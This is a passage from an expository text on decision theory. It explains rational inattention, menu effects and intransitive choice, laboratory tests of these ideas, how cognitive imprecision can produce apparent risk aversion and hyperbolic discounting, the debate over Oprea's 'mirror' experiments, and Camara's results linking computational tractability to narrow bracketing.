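Some options have zero weight, so the agent does not take them in any state. In one of Matějka and McKay's examples, a traveller can take a train, which is worth 1/2 for certain, or a red bus or a blue bus. Each bus is equally likely to be fast, which is worth 1, or slow, which is worth 0. Suppose λ is 0.4 and the correlation between the buses' speeds is −0.4, so that exactly one bus is fast 70% of the time. The train is best when both buses are slow, which happens 15% of the time, but the traveller never takes it because they use all their attention to find out which bus is faster.

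An agent's consideration set is the set of options it sometimes chooses. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) point out in *Rational Inattention*, a survey of the theory, that this set is usually small even when there are infinitely many possible options. For example, a shop that could charge any price may alternate between a regular price and a sale price.

The buses come from an older argument about independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is a different rule from the independence axiom of expected utility theory. It requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options to stay the same whatever other options are available. Suppose someone takes the train half the time and the red bus half the time, and the bus company adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. Under the rule, the train and the red bus must stay equally likely. The traveller doesn't care about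 colour, so the blue bus is as likely as the red one, and the train's share falls to a third. Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that a bus in another colour shouldn't make anyone less likely to take the train. A rationally inattentive traveller who knows the buses are otherwise identical rightly breaks the rule, treating them as one option and still taking the train half the time.

### How a new option makes an old one more popular

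Regularity is a weaker rule and harder to give up, since it only forbids a new option from making an old one more popular. Hay and colleagues' example of X, Y and Z broke it, and Matějka and McKay show that rational inattention breaks it too. Here is a case of their example, with λ at 0.5:

| | State 1 (probability 0.75) | State 2 (probability 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Action 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
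| Action 3 | 3 | −3 |

When the menu has only actions 1 and 2, an agent that learns nothing does best with action 2, which gives 1/2. Knowing the state for certain would let it switch to action 1 in state 2, which would raise its average payoff by 0.125 to 0.625, but learning the state subtracts 0.5 × 0.562, or 0.281. A less precise signal subtracts less, but still more than it adds. If the agent always takes action 2, then action 1 scores 0.75 × *e*<sup>−1</sup> + 0.25 × *e* = 0.955 in the test above, which is less than 1. So the agent learns nothing and never takes action 1.

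The agent can now also take action 3. Its average payoff of 1.5 makes it the best choice for an agent that learns nothing, but taking it in state 2 loses 3. Knowing the state would raise the average payoff from 1.5 to 2.5, a gain far larger than the 0.281 deducted for learning it with certainty. The agent therefore chooses an almost perfect signal. It takes action 3 when the signal indicates state 1, and when it indicates state 2, it takes action 1, the best action in that state.

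The exact solution gives action 1 a weight of 0.2504 and action 3 a weight of 0.7496. Action 2, which the agent used to take every time, now has a weight of zero and scores only 0.37 in the test. Adding action 3 has raised the share of action 1 from zero to 25% overall, and from zero to 99.9% in state 2. Matějka and McKay prove that, for any λ above zero, there are starting probabilities and payoffs for action 3 that produce this sort of reversal.

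Economists usually explain random choice with a random utility model, in which a person's tastes vary from one occasion to the next. On each occasion the person draws a ranking of all the options and takes the highest-ranked one on the menu. Any ranking that puts action 1 above actions 2 and 3 also puts it above action 2 alone, so adding action 3 can't make the person choose action 1 more often. The model therefore can't explain Matějka and McKay's example, where the agent never chooses action 1 from two options but chooses it 25% of the time from three. The same argument rules out signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, where people get a noisy signal whose quality doesn't depend on the menu. In the example, the agent's tastes never change and it makes the best decision at each stage, but its choices shift because the menu changes what is worth knowing.

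The effect fades as information gets easier to acquire. When λ is 0.25, the agent takes action 1 from the menu of two actions 17% of the time and from the menu of three 25% of the time. When λ is 0.1, the figures are 24.7% and 25%. An agent that can acquire information without effort takes action 1 whenever the state is 2, with either menu.

### Choices that go in a circle

Maćkowiak and colleagues note that transitivity can fail for the same reason. A small change to the last example makes it fail. Suppose A yields 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, B yields 1/2 in both, and C yields 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. State 1 again has probability 0.75, and λ is 0.5.

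The choice between B and C repeats the one between actions 2 and 1, so the agent always takes B without looking. The payoffs of A and B also differ by half a unit in each state, so the agent always takes A without looking. But the payoffs of A and C differ by a whole unit, which makes a signal worth acquiring. In state 2, the agent then chooses C over A 61% of the time, even though it always chooses A over B and B over C.

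The agent errs only in the two choices with less at stake, and only because it treats the three choices separately, even though one look at the state would be enough for all of them. An observer who doesn't know the state also can't see the circle, because across both states the agent chooses A over C 83% of the time. Halving λ removes the circle. In state 2 the agent then chooses B over A 61% of the time, C over B 61% and C over A 95%, which matches the order of their actual payoffs.

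### The consistency that remains

Limited attention can account for random choices, menu effects and circles, but not for every pattern of choice. In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean (2014) worked out which patterns it rules out. They assume that an observer knows the payoffs and sees how often the agent takes each option in each state, but knows nothing about the agent's information costs.

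Their first condition, called no improving action switches, concerns all the occasions on which the agent chose a given option. Given how often each state held on those occasions, no other option should have had a higher average payoff. If someone's bets on red are right only 40% of the time, and the only other bet is blue at the same odds, they would have done better to bet on blue every time they bet on red, so they are misusing whatever information they have.

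The second condition, no improving attention cycles, compares different problems. Caplin and Dean give an example with two equally likely states. In the first problem, matching the state pays 10 in one state and 20 in the other, and the agent is right two thirds of the time. In the second, matching pays 10 in either state, and the agent is right three quarters of the time. Its average payoffs are 10 and 7.5, for a total of 17.5. If it had used its more accurate way of looking in the first problem and its less accurate way in the second, it would have earned 11.25 and 6.67, for a total of 17.92. It would have gathered exactly the same information overall, so no cost of information can explain why it didn't swap. The condition forbids any reshuffling of attention between problems that raises the total payoff.

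Caplin and Dean proved that choices satisfy both conditions if and only if some cost of information makes them optimal. This cost doesn't have to be based on entropy, and some kinds of information may be impossible to get. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) showed that the second condition is a special case of the generalized axiom of revealed preference, which economists use to check whether a shopper's purchases could all have come from one set of tastes. The agent's choices between options can therefore form a circle, as long as its choices between ways of paying attention don't. The regularity failure and the circle above satisfy both conditions, and both inconsistencies disappear when the description of an outcome includes the information cost of reaching it.

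In Matějka and McKay's model, where an agent chooses its own information, improving an option never makes the agent less likely to take it. This can fail when the agent's information is fixed. Matějka and McKay give an example with two equally likely states, in which one option pays −2 and 4, and another pays 0 and −2. The agent can observe the second option's payoff to within one unit. This tells it the state, so it takes the second option half the time. If the second option is improved to pay 0 in both states, observing its payoff no longer reveals the state, and the agent always takes the first option.

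### What people do in the laboratory

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested all this with pictures of 100 red and blue balls. In most rounds, either 49 or 51 of the balls were red, and each option's payoff depended on which. People could look for as long as they liked at no charge, so anyone could have counted the balls and been right every time, and a few people did. The others had to stay until everybody had finished, so they mainly saved effort by not counting. Payoffs were chances of winning a cash prize, which avoids having to guess how much people value different sums of money.

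One experiment copied the regularity example. A safe option gave a 50% chance of $20. A second option gave a slightly lower chance if there were 49 red balls and a slightly higher chance if there were 51 (40% and 55% in one version). Half the rounds also included a third option, which always won with 49 red balls and never with 51. Adding it should make people look harder, and those who find 51 red balls should then take the second option.

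The 28 participants did this. With 51 red balls, they chose the second option 28% of the time from the pair and 56% when the third was added. With 49 red balls, the figures were 4.8% and 6.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. This counts against the simplest rival explanation, that the third option just made the second look better by contrast, because people should then have chosen the second more often in both cases. The sample is small, though, and only 39% of the participants individually violated regularity by a statistically significant margin.

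In another experiment, 52 people guessed whether there were 49 or 51 red balls. A correct guess gave them a 5%, 40%, 70% or 95% chance of winning $40. Accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. In this task, Caplin and Dean's second condition requires only that accuracy never fall as the reward rises. No significant violation of either condition appeared for 81% of participants, while 17% violated only the second and 2% only the first.

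The entropy price did much worse. For a guess with reward *r*, the choice rule predicts an accuracy of

$$\frac{e^{r/\lambda}}{1 + e^{r/\lambda}}$$

Being right 67% of the time for 5 points implies that λ is about 7 points. With that λ, people should have been right 99.7% of the time for 40 points, but they were right 71% of the time. Pooling people exaggerates the failure, because a group in which half always guess and half always count will average 75% at any reward. But Dean and Neligh also compared each person's accuracy at different rewards. In 66 of 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly less than the entropy model predicts, and in 8 it rose significantly more. Caplin and Dean had already reported in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy* (2013) that people respond too weakly to rewards.

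Entropy depends only on probabilities, so it also ignores how alike two states look. In a further experiment, 23 people had to say whether the number of red balls was above or below a cut-off. In the widest version, the number could be anything from 41 to 60. Each extra ball of distance from 50 raised the chance of a correct answer by about three percentage points. If the effort of paying attention depended only on entropy, people should have been as accurate with 51 red balls as with 60, because the reward for a correct answer was always $10.

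Dean and Neligh got mixed results when they varied the starting probabilities instead, in an experiment with 54 people. Participants generally made good use of what they knew. Even when one state had an 85% chance, those who bet against it were right about half the time, which is roughly the minimum that the first condition allows. The entropy price also implies that some people should stop looking once one state is likely enough and always bet on that state. Only about 30% of those people did so, although this was a larger share than among the people who should have kept looking.

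In Dean and Neligh's best-fitting models, accuracy responds more flexibly to rewards and similar states are harder to tell apart, so the exact percentages in the worked examples above aren't reliable forecasts of what people will do. The regularity failure is more robust because it requires only that an agent pay more attention when there is more to gain.

Whether people can look harder depends on the task. In Sims's 2003 version of the theory, the agent has a fixed capacity for information instead of an attention cost. Raising all the rewards together then has no effect, because the agent already uses all its capacity. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) derives a test for any model of this kind. If someone would have earned more in one problem by looking the way they did in another, their capacity can't have been fixed, because a fixed capacity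 would have let them look that way in both.

They applied the test to five tasks from earlier experiments and rejected fixed capacity in three. The first was Dean and Neligh's guessing task. In the second, people judged whether a group of 24 shapes contained more heptagons or nonagons, and higher rewards raised their accuracy from 63% to 68%. In the third, people counted between 38 and 42 dots and were about 1.5 times as accurate in the top quarter of rewards as in the bottom quarter. Rewards made no significant difference to accuracy in the other two tasks. One was checking simple equations, perhaps because people were already right more than 80% of the time for the smallest reward. In the other, the same 81 people who had counted dots judged whether an angle was 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 degrees. The raw averages for the shapes and angles tasks violate Caplin and Dean's second condition, but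 the drops in accuracy are small enough to be chance.

Recounting dots more slowly reduces errors, but looking longer at an angle apparently doesn't. Caplin and colleagues suggest that even a small reward is enough to make people judge angles as accurately as they can by eye, or that doing better would take more effort than any of these rewards was worth. If the first explanation is right, errors about dots would shrink as attention took less effort, while errors about angles would remain unless people could use a tool such as a protractor.

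Caplin, Martin and Marx also ran the test on a machine-learning system that looks for pneumonia in chest x-rays, after training it with different penalties for its errors. They report that its predictions satisfied both of Caplin and Dean's conditions but were incompatible with fixed capacity. The penalties therefore seem to have changed how much the system learned from the x-rays, as well as which mistakes it tended to make.

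## Can imprecise mental calculation explain odd attitudes to risk and delay?

People often turn down small bets at favourable odds. They also plan to wait for a larger reward, then take a smaller one when it becomes available. Economists usually explain the first habit by a dislike of risk or loss, and the second by impatience. But people without these preferences could show both habits if they calculate imprecisely and sensibly allow for that imprecision.

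The agents in the last section had to pay for information about the world. Here the agent may know every amount and date, but its impression of what they are worth is noisy. An unusually high impression is more likely to be too high than too low, so the agent does best to move each impression part of the way towards the average of what it expects to meet:

$$\text{estimate} = \mu + \beta\,(s - \mu), \qquad \beta = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \nu^2}$$

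Here *s* is the impression, μ is the average value the agent expects, σ² is the variance of the true values around that average, and ν² is the variance of the noise. Together, μ and σ² describe the agent's prior. If ν² is a quarter of σ², then β is 0.8 and the agent's estimate lies four fifths of the way from the average to its impression.

### Why a fair bet looks too small

Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, apply this formula to sums of money. They assume people represent numbers on a logarithmic scale, so the noise grows in proportion to the amount. People judge the number of dots in a cloud this way, and find telling 100 from 120 about as hard as telling 10 from 12. Written numbers seem to work similarly. When people estimate the prices of products, the spread of their guesses grows in proportion to the price. The noise matters when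 the answer isn't obvious from the numbers, as when someone has to judge whether a 58% chance of $18.70 beats $11.10 for sure. Khaw and colleagues don't think anyone confuses $20 with $22.

On a logarithmic scale, leaning towards the average compresses ratios. A payoff that is twice as large seems only 2<sup>β</sup> times as large. An agent choosing between a sure amount *C* and a chance *p* of winning *X* is therefore indifferent, in the sense of taking the gamble half the time, when

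$$\frac{X}{C} = \left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A fair bet has *X*/*C* equal to 1/*p*. Since β is less than 1, the agent needs better odds than that.

In 1951, Mosteller and Nogee repeatedly asked people whether they would pay five cents for an even chance of winning some larger sum. One of them was indifferent when the prize was about 10.7 cents, or 7% more than the fair prize of 10 cents. Khaw and colleagues fitted this person's choices with σ at 0.26 and the noise, ν, at 0.07, which makes β 0.93. Ten cents then seems only 1.91 times as large as five cents, so an even chance of winning it seems worth less than five cents. The formula gives an indifference point of 10.5 cents. Both fitted numbers are plausible. The logarithms of the prizes on offer had a standard deviation of 0.34, not far from σ, and ν is less than half the noise people show when they compare clouds of dots.

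Expected utility theory, which explains caution by assuming that each extra dollar matters less as a person gets richer, can't explain a 7% premium on a bet of five cents. If a person with $1,000 gained the same utility from every doubling of their wealth, they would ask for a prize of 10.00025 cents. To ask for 10.7 cents, they would have to own only 36 cents. In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin made the general point that anyone cautious enough to refuse such small bets for this reason would also have to refuse absurdly good large ones. In the noisy model, the premium depends only on the ratio of the two amounts, so it is the same percentage for five cents as for five dollars.

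To test this, Khaw and colleagues gave 20 students at Columbia University several hundred choices each between a sure amount, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58% chance of up to four times as much. They avoided round numbers to discourage exact arithmetic. The students' choices depended almost entirely on the ratio of the two amounts. The pooled data favoured a single curve for all stakes over a separate curve for each sure amount by more than 400,000 to 1. When the prizes were largest, though, the students took the gamble somewhat less often than the single curve implies.

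This scale-free pattern has limits. Holt and Laury found that people became more cautious when real prizes rose to hundreds of dollars, where the declining value of each extra dollar may start to matter. *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022) also found that the percentage premium varied with the stakes when people stated what they would pay for a lottery.

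Better evidence for the model comes from differences between people. Noise makes choices both more random and more cautious, so the most erratic people should also be the most cautious, and among the Columbia students they generally were. Standard theories don't predict this, because they set caution and randomness separately. Garcia and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that people who were worse at comparing clouds of dots were both more random and more cautious with lotteries. Their experiment measured the limit in a separate task, which comes close to the test that the resource-rational models of bias lacked. Gerhardt and colleagues found that people became more cautious when they had something else to keep in mind, which suggests that the limit is on mental resources.

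### Why the wording of an offer matters

The same compression makes people take risks to avoid losses. If a loss of $200 seems only 1.91 times as bad as a loss of $100, an even chance of losing $200 looks better than losing $100 for sure. Kahneman and Tversky used this reversal to change people's choices by changing only how the options were described. Suppose someone receives $200 and must then choose between another $100 for sure and an even chance of another $200. Someone else receives $400 and must choose between losing $100 for sure and an even chance of losing $200. Both are choosing between $300 for sure and an even chance of $200 or $400. In problems of this form, most people took the sure amount in the first version and the gamble in the second.

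Economists call this reference dependence, because people seem to care about gains and losses from a reference point instead of how much they end up with. The agent in Khaw and colleagues' model cares only about its final wealth, but it still chooses differently in the two versions because it must represent each amount as stated before combining them.

Representing gains separately from total wealth can be an efficient use of limited precision. If someone with $50,000 represented their total wealth with 7% noise, their impression would typically be off by $3,500, and they could not tell a gain of $5 from a gain of $10. If they represented the gains themselves with the same 7% noise, the error would typically be about 35 cents for the $5 gain and 70 cents for the $10 gain. Leaving out existing wealth loses nothing when the stakes are small, because it is the same whichever option they take.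 Precision also seems to adapt to the amounts people expect. Frydman and Jin found that choices between lotteries became less random when the payoffs varied over a narrower range.

The efficiency depends on where the model places the noise. An agent that could add the initial gift to the later gain or loss exactly, before forming any impression, would see the same problem in both versions and choose the same way. The model can also make losses weigh more than gains if people expect the two to differ in size. Khaw and colleagues leave open whether those expectations would be reasonable, so the model doesn't establish that losses should weigh more.

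An agent's perception of probabilities can be noisy too. Suppose its prior centres on even odds, and it shrinks the log odds it perceives toward that prior by 30%. Odds of nine to one against then look like 4.7 to one against, so a 10% chance looks like 18%. By symmetry, a 90% chance looks like 82%. The agent therefore pays too much for unlikely gains and too little for likely ones. It also pays too much to avoid unlikely losses and too little to avoid likely ones. This is the fourfold pattern central to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice.

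### Discounting without impatience

Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, apply the same correction to time. Their agent cares about the future exactly as much as the present, but has to imagine how good a future event will be. The further off the event is, the noisier the simulation. If the noise variance grows in proportion to the delay *t* and the average event in the prior is worth zero, then the agent's average estimate of an event is its true value multiplied by

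$$D(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha t}$$

where α is the noise variance for one period of delay divided by the variance of the prior. If α is 0.1 per day, a reward worth 10 looks on average like 5 when it is ten days away. An economist who assumed that the agent foresaw the reward perfectly would conclude that it was impatient.

This curve is a hyperbola. The apparent discount rate falls from 10% a day at first to 5% after ten days and 2.5% after thirty. Under exponential discounting, the textbook assumption, the rate is the same at every delay, and the agent never changes its mind just because time has passed. Noise would produce an exponential curve only if its variance grew exponentially with the delay, which Gabaix and Laibson consider a heroic assumption.

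A falling discount rate can reverse a choice. Suppose the agent can have a reward worth 10 or, ten days later, one worth 15.

| Days until the smaller reward | Average estimate of the smaller | Average estimate of the larger |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 7.5 |

These are averages, and individual choices vary with the noise. If the prior over values has a standard deviation of 10, 53% of such agents choose the larger reward thirty days ahead, but 69% choose the smaller one when it is available immediately.

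Imperfect foresight can make a bad event look good from a distance, whereas ordinary impatience only makes distant events matter less. The further away an event is, the more its estimated value moves towards the prior's average, which need not be zero. If the average outing is worth 1, a dull outing worth 0.5 looks better the further away it is, and an unpleasant one worth −1 looks pleasant when it is more than ten days off.

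### Is the agent inconsistent over time?

Stable preferences allow a change of plan after learning something new, and this agent has learned what the smaller reward is really worth. Gabaix and Laibson compare it to a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Swerving would mean a loss of 2 and hitting the hole a loss of 4, but most potholes cause a loss of about 1 and this one is hard to make out. The driver's average estimate is 1.3, so they drive on. When they hit the hole they wish they had swerved, but nobody would say that their preferences had changed.

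An agent with a self-control problem might pay to remove some of its future options if it foresaw the problem. The badly informed agent wouldn't, because it will have better information when it chooses later. It also can't predict which way it will change its mind, because, given its current evidence, it expects its later estimate to equal its present one on average. Someone who knows the true values can predict the change and might profit from it, but they would be exploiting the agent's ignorance.

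Real people fit this description only in part. Gabaix and Laibson note that people in experiments will pay little or nothing to commit themselves. But people with a self-control problem they didn't recognize wouldn't pay for commitment either, so this evidence can't separate the two explanations. Changing how well subjects can foresee the consequences is more useful. Blanchard and Hayden found that monkeys discounted rewards by about 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but very little in a foraging task with the same timing. In a study by Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, people who had to wait an hour before dividing work between now and later chose more patiently than people who decided at once. When Liebman and Luttmer explained to older American workers the benefits of delaying Social Security, early retirement fell by four percentage points. A fixed taste for the present would not explain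 these differences, though Gabaix and Laibson accept that real impatience may exist alongside poor foresight.

### Lotteries with the risk removed

If odd choices about risk come from difficult calculations, people should still make them when the risk is removed but the calculation stays the same. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tests this by asking participants to value sets of 100 boxes, such as 10 boxes containing $25 and 90 containing nothing. In the lottery version, participants received the contents of one box chosen at random. In the "mirror" version, they received the average amount across all the boxes, which in this example is $2.50 for certain. Attitudes to risk can't affect what a mirror is worth, so valuing this one at anything other than $2.50 is a mistake.

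The main treatment included 184 of the study's 673 participants. They overvalued mirrors with a few full boxes and undervalued mirrors with many, and did the reverse with losses. This fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. A pattern resembling loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, was 80% as strong. Participants who showed these patterns strongly in one version tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. If a taste for risk were the cause, participants should have shown the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14% did.

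Replacing 100 boxes with four and using easier sums changed little. Oprea concludes that people were avoiding the effort of setting up the problem more than they were struggling with the arithmetic. Among 113 university students playing for five times as much money, the fourfold pattern was considerably weaker in both lotteries and mirrors. The pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and apparent loss aversion fell to 54%.

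Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data and concluded that the experiment had mostly measured confusion. Simonsohn reported on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, that 75% of participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among those who got none wrong, the median valuation of mirrors was correct, while the median valuation of lotteries still followed prospect theory. About 21% of all participants made choices such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of the same amount, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

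Confused answers can look like the fourfold pattern. Someone who picks at random between $0 and $25 will answer $12.50 on average, which is too much for a 10% chance of $25 and too little for a 90% chance. If they are careless with both lotteries and mirrors, their errors in the two will also be correlated. Wu avoided this problem by asking people to choose between two options instead of stating a value, since random answers then push the results towards an even split. In that experiment, people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones, but not in their choices about mirrors. However, Oprea cites an experiment by Vieider in which choices between pairs of options were nearly identical for lotteries and mirrors.

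In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) objects that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants, who had to correct each mistake before continuing. Error rates on the relevant mirror questions fell by more than half during the training. Even among participants who made no errors in training, the average valuation of mirrors was wrong in the direction prospect theory predicts in every task that tested for it, and the correlation between mirror and lottery valuations was about as strong as before. Oprea also denies having claimed that people treat lotteries and mirrors identically. Oprea's *Reply to Data Colada* adds that careless answers are one of the shortcuts the mirrors were meant to detect.

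The reply is convincing about the training but less so about the averages. A mirror worth $2.50 leaves much more room to err upwards than downwards, so a careless minority could make the average wrong even if most people answered correctly. Careless answering is also hard to distinguish from noisy calculation. As the noise in Khaw and colleagues' model grows, β falls towards zero and every estimate approaches the average of the prior, much as a careless person's answers cluster around the middle of the scale. In Oprea's data, changing how people were asked for valuations had about four times as much effect as removing the risk, which suggests that the scale matters a lot.

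Mistakes in valuing complicated offers therefore explain a good part of what this kind of experiment measures. They probably explain less in older studies with simpler questions, where far fewer people gave plainly wrong answers. The people who understood Oprea's task best still mostly priced lotteries as prospect theory predicts while pricing mirrors correctly. Their lottery prices may reflect a real attitude to risk, or lotteries may be harder to value than mirrors, as Oprea suggests.

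In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) used the same approach to study delay. They asked people to value immediate payments that required similar calculations to delayed ones, and found a nearly identical hyperbolic pattern. Making the problems more complex strengthened the pattern, which was also correlated with inconsistent choices and with people's doubts about their answers. Enke and Graeber (2021) had found that these doubts also help to explain why choices about delayed rewards often violate transitivity, and that people who worried about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. Gabaix and Laibson's explanation is about imagining future events, but a laboratory payment of a known sum on a known date leaves little to imagine. Much of the apparent impatience for such payments seems to come from the calculation.

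### What more precise arithmetic would change

In Khaw and colleagues' model, the premium for risk grows with the square of the noise. If the person who wanted an even chance of 10.5 cents in exchange for five cents became ten times as precise, they would accept anything above about 10.005 cents, and the premium would fall from 5.2% to 0.05%. Their choices would also become less random, and the difference between the $200 and $400 versions of the same offer would almost disappear. These inconsistencies shrink as precise arithmetic takes less effort, provided the agent uses that arithmetic to make the choice. Most of Oprea's participants could have multiplied $20 by three quarters, but their valuations hardly improved when the problem was that easy. An agent that really dislikes risk would still dislike it, and its choices would reflect that more consistently.

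Precise arithmetic should also remove the hyperbolic pattern for known sums on known dates, but it helps less with events that the agent has to imagine. Running more simulations reduces independent errors, but not an error that every simulation shares because they all lack the same fact. Suppose half of the noise variance in the earlier example comes from facts that the agent can't yet obtain. Then α can't fall below 0.05, and however many simulations the agent runs, it will on average value a reward ten days away at 67% of its true value. It will still sometimes change its mind, with good reason, as the day approaches.

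## Does computational hardness force an agent to choose inconsistently?

The agents in the last section would choose more consistently if they calculated more precisely, but precision is not enough when an agent has many decisions to make and the best choice in one depends on the others. Tversky and Kahneman found in 1981 that people can choose badly with only two decisions. Rabin and Weizsäcker's *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* gives a version of Tversky and Kahneman's problem in pounds. People choose between a sure gain of £2.40 and a 25% chance of gaining £10, and also between a sure loss of £7.50 and a 75% chance of losing £10. Many take the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75% chance of losing £7.60. The two options they rejected give a 25% chance of gaining £2.50 and a 75% chance of losing £7.50, which is 10p better in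 either case.

People who make this mistake answer each question separately and ignore how the two interact. Economists call it choice bracketing when people split their decisions into groups and decide each group separately, and narrow bracketing when each group contains only one decision. Comparing the four possible combinations would reveal the mistake. But 30 yes-or-no decisions have over a billion combinations, and 60 have over a billion billion. The economist Modibo Camara proved that for most utility functions no method avoids this growth, provided that some widely believed conjectures in computer science are true. An agent that always decides in a reasonable time must then either bracket its choices or violate the axioms of expected utility theory.

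### Which consistent choices are tractable?

*Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara 2021) studies an agent that makes *n* decisions at once. Each decision yields an uncertain amount, so an outcome is a list of amounts $(x_1, \dots, x_n)$, such as an investor's income from each of *n* assets. The agent's choices are consistent if, on every menu, they maximize the expected value of the same continuous utility function *u* of the whole list. The possible menus include every "product menu", in which each decision has its own options and the agent may combine them freely. No budget links the decisions in a product menu, so any computational difficulty comes from the utility function.

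Camara then adds the axiom that the agent's choices must be tractable, meaning that they can be computed in time polynomial in the length of the menu's description. If there are *n* decisions, each with *k* options whose payoffs depend on which of *m* events happens, the description is roughly *nmk* long, but there are $k^n$ combinations to compare. The axiom is weak enough to allow an algorithm that takes $n^{100}$ steps. It also applies equally to a child and to an expert with a supercomputer, because it limits only how fast the time grows with the length of the description.

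The first theorem covers agents for whom the decisions are interchangeable, as an investor's sources of income usually are. If P ≠ NP, a conjecture explained below, such an agent can be both consistent and tractable only if its utility function has the form

$$u(x) = f(x_1) + f(x_2) + \dots + f(x_n)$$

An agent can maximize this sum by making each decision separately, so it chooses as a narrow bracketer would.

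Under this restriction, an investor who cares only about total income has to be neutral towards risk, because a function of total income has this form only if it is a straight line. An investor could dislike risk and still satisfy the theorem, for example by adding up the square roots of the separate incomes, but would then value a dollar from each of two assets at 2 and two dollars from one asset at 1.41, although both buy the same things. Camara counts such choices as consistent because the two lists of incomes are different outcomes. Under Gustafsson's rule, outcomes differ only where it is rational to care about the difference. The two lists would then be the same outcome, since a dollar is worth the same whichever asset it came from, and the choices would be inconsistent.

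### Why a curved utility function makes the problem hard

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Computer scientists show that a problem is hard with a reduction, an argument that a fast method for the problem would also solve one of the hardest problems in NP.

Suppose an investor must buy one share in each of three projects, choosing either the red or the blue version of each share. Each pair of projects has a red event and a blue event, and one of these six equally likely events will happen. In the red event for projects 1 and 2, each of those two projects pays $1 if the investor holds its red share, and project 3 pays nothing. In the blue event for the same pair, each pays $1 if the investor holds its blue share.

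If the investor holds different colours in projects 1 and 2, they receive $1 in each of that pair's two events. If they hold the same colour in both, they receive $2 in one event and nothing in the other. The average income is $1 either way. But if the investor's utility is the square root of total income, different colours give an average utility of 1 and matching colours only 0.71, so the investor wants as many pairs as possible to have different colours. With three projects, at most two of the three pairs can differ, which gives an average utility of 0.90.

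Finding the best portfolio is easy with three projects. With hundreds, and events for only some of the pairs, it amounts to the maximum cut problem, which is like dividing people between two rooms so that as many pairs of enemies as possible are apart. Like hundreds of other problems, maximum cut has a polynomial-time algorithm only if P = NP, so the same is true of always finding the best portfolio.

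A narrow bracketer considers each project alone, so they never notice the puzzle. Each project's red and blue shares have the same chance of paying $1, so the investor has no reason to prefer either and may buy three red shares, which give an average utility of 0.71. A risk-neutral investor would also be indifferent but would lose nothing, because every portfolio pays $1 on average.

Maximum cut doesn't work for an investor who likes risk, since they would simply buy red shares in everything. Camara's proof has to cover every utility function that treats the decisions alike and isn't a sum. For any such function there are two amounts, *a* and *b*, for which

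$$u(a, a, \dots) + u(b, b, \dots) \neq u(a, b, \dots) + u(b, a, \dots)$$

when the other amounts stay fixed. With amounts of 0 and 1, the investor who dislikes risk has 1.41 on the left and 2 on the right. Camara uses one puzzle for functions where the left side is larger and another for functions where it is smaller. Both puzzles consist of a list of statements such as "*v* is true or *w* is false". The solver must decide which variables are true so that as many of the statements as possible hold, or as few as possible.

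In the reduction, each of the agent's decisions sets one variable to true or false, and each statement has its own events. The payoffs make utility depend only on whether the statement holds. If utility is the square of total income, for example, each statement has three equally likely events with payoffs of 1 or about 0.82. The average utility is then 1.56 if the statement holds, whether one or both of its parts are true, and 0.67 if it doesn't. An agent that maximizes expected utility therefore solves the puzzle.

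### When only some decisions interact

Many decisions are not interchangeable. Where someone lives affects how much they want petrol, snow boots and swimsuits, but buying one of these products hardly affects how much they want the others. The person can plan each purchase separately for every possible home, then choose the home with the best set of plans. Camara calls such methods dynamic choice bracketing. They can be tractable even though the utility function isn't a simple sum.

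To work out how much interaction is too much, Camara draws a graph with a dot for each decision and a line between any two decisions that interact. Deleting dots and merging pairs joined by a line can reduce the graph to a cluster in which every dot is joined to every other. The graph's Hadwiger number is the number of dots in the largest cluster that can be made this way. For the person choosing a home, it is 2, however many products there are. For a shopper who considers breakfast foods together, meat together and fruit together, it is the number of products in the largest group.

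A utility function is Hadwiger separable if the Hadwiger number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. Roughly, doubling the number of decisions adds at most a fixed amount to the Hadwiger number. Camara proved that an agent can tractably maximize expected utility on product menus if its utility function has this property. Under a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, the property is also necessary. An investor's utility function lacks this property if it is a curved function of total income, because every asset then interacts with every other.

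### Doing better by breaking the axioms

An investor whose true utility is the square root of total income therefore can't always find the best portfolio in reasonable time. They could still obey the axioms by maximizing a different, tractable utility function, but the results can be very bad.

Suppose there are 100 projects and 102 equally likely events. Each project offers a solo share, which pays $1 in one event of its own, and a joint share, which pays $1 in either of the two remaining events, which are the same for every project. A narrow bracketer buys all the joint shares because each pays twice as often as a solo share. They then receive $100 in two events and nothing in the other 100, for an average utility of 0.20. Buying all the solo shares would have given 0.98. With 10,000 projects, the joint shares give 0.02 and the solo shares almost 1.

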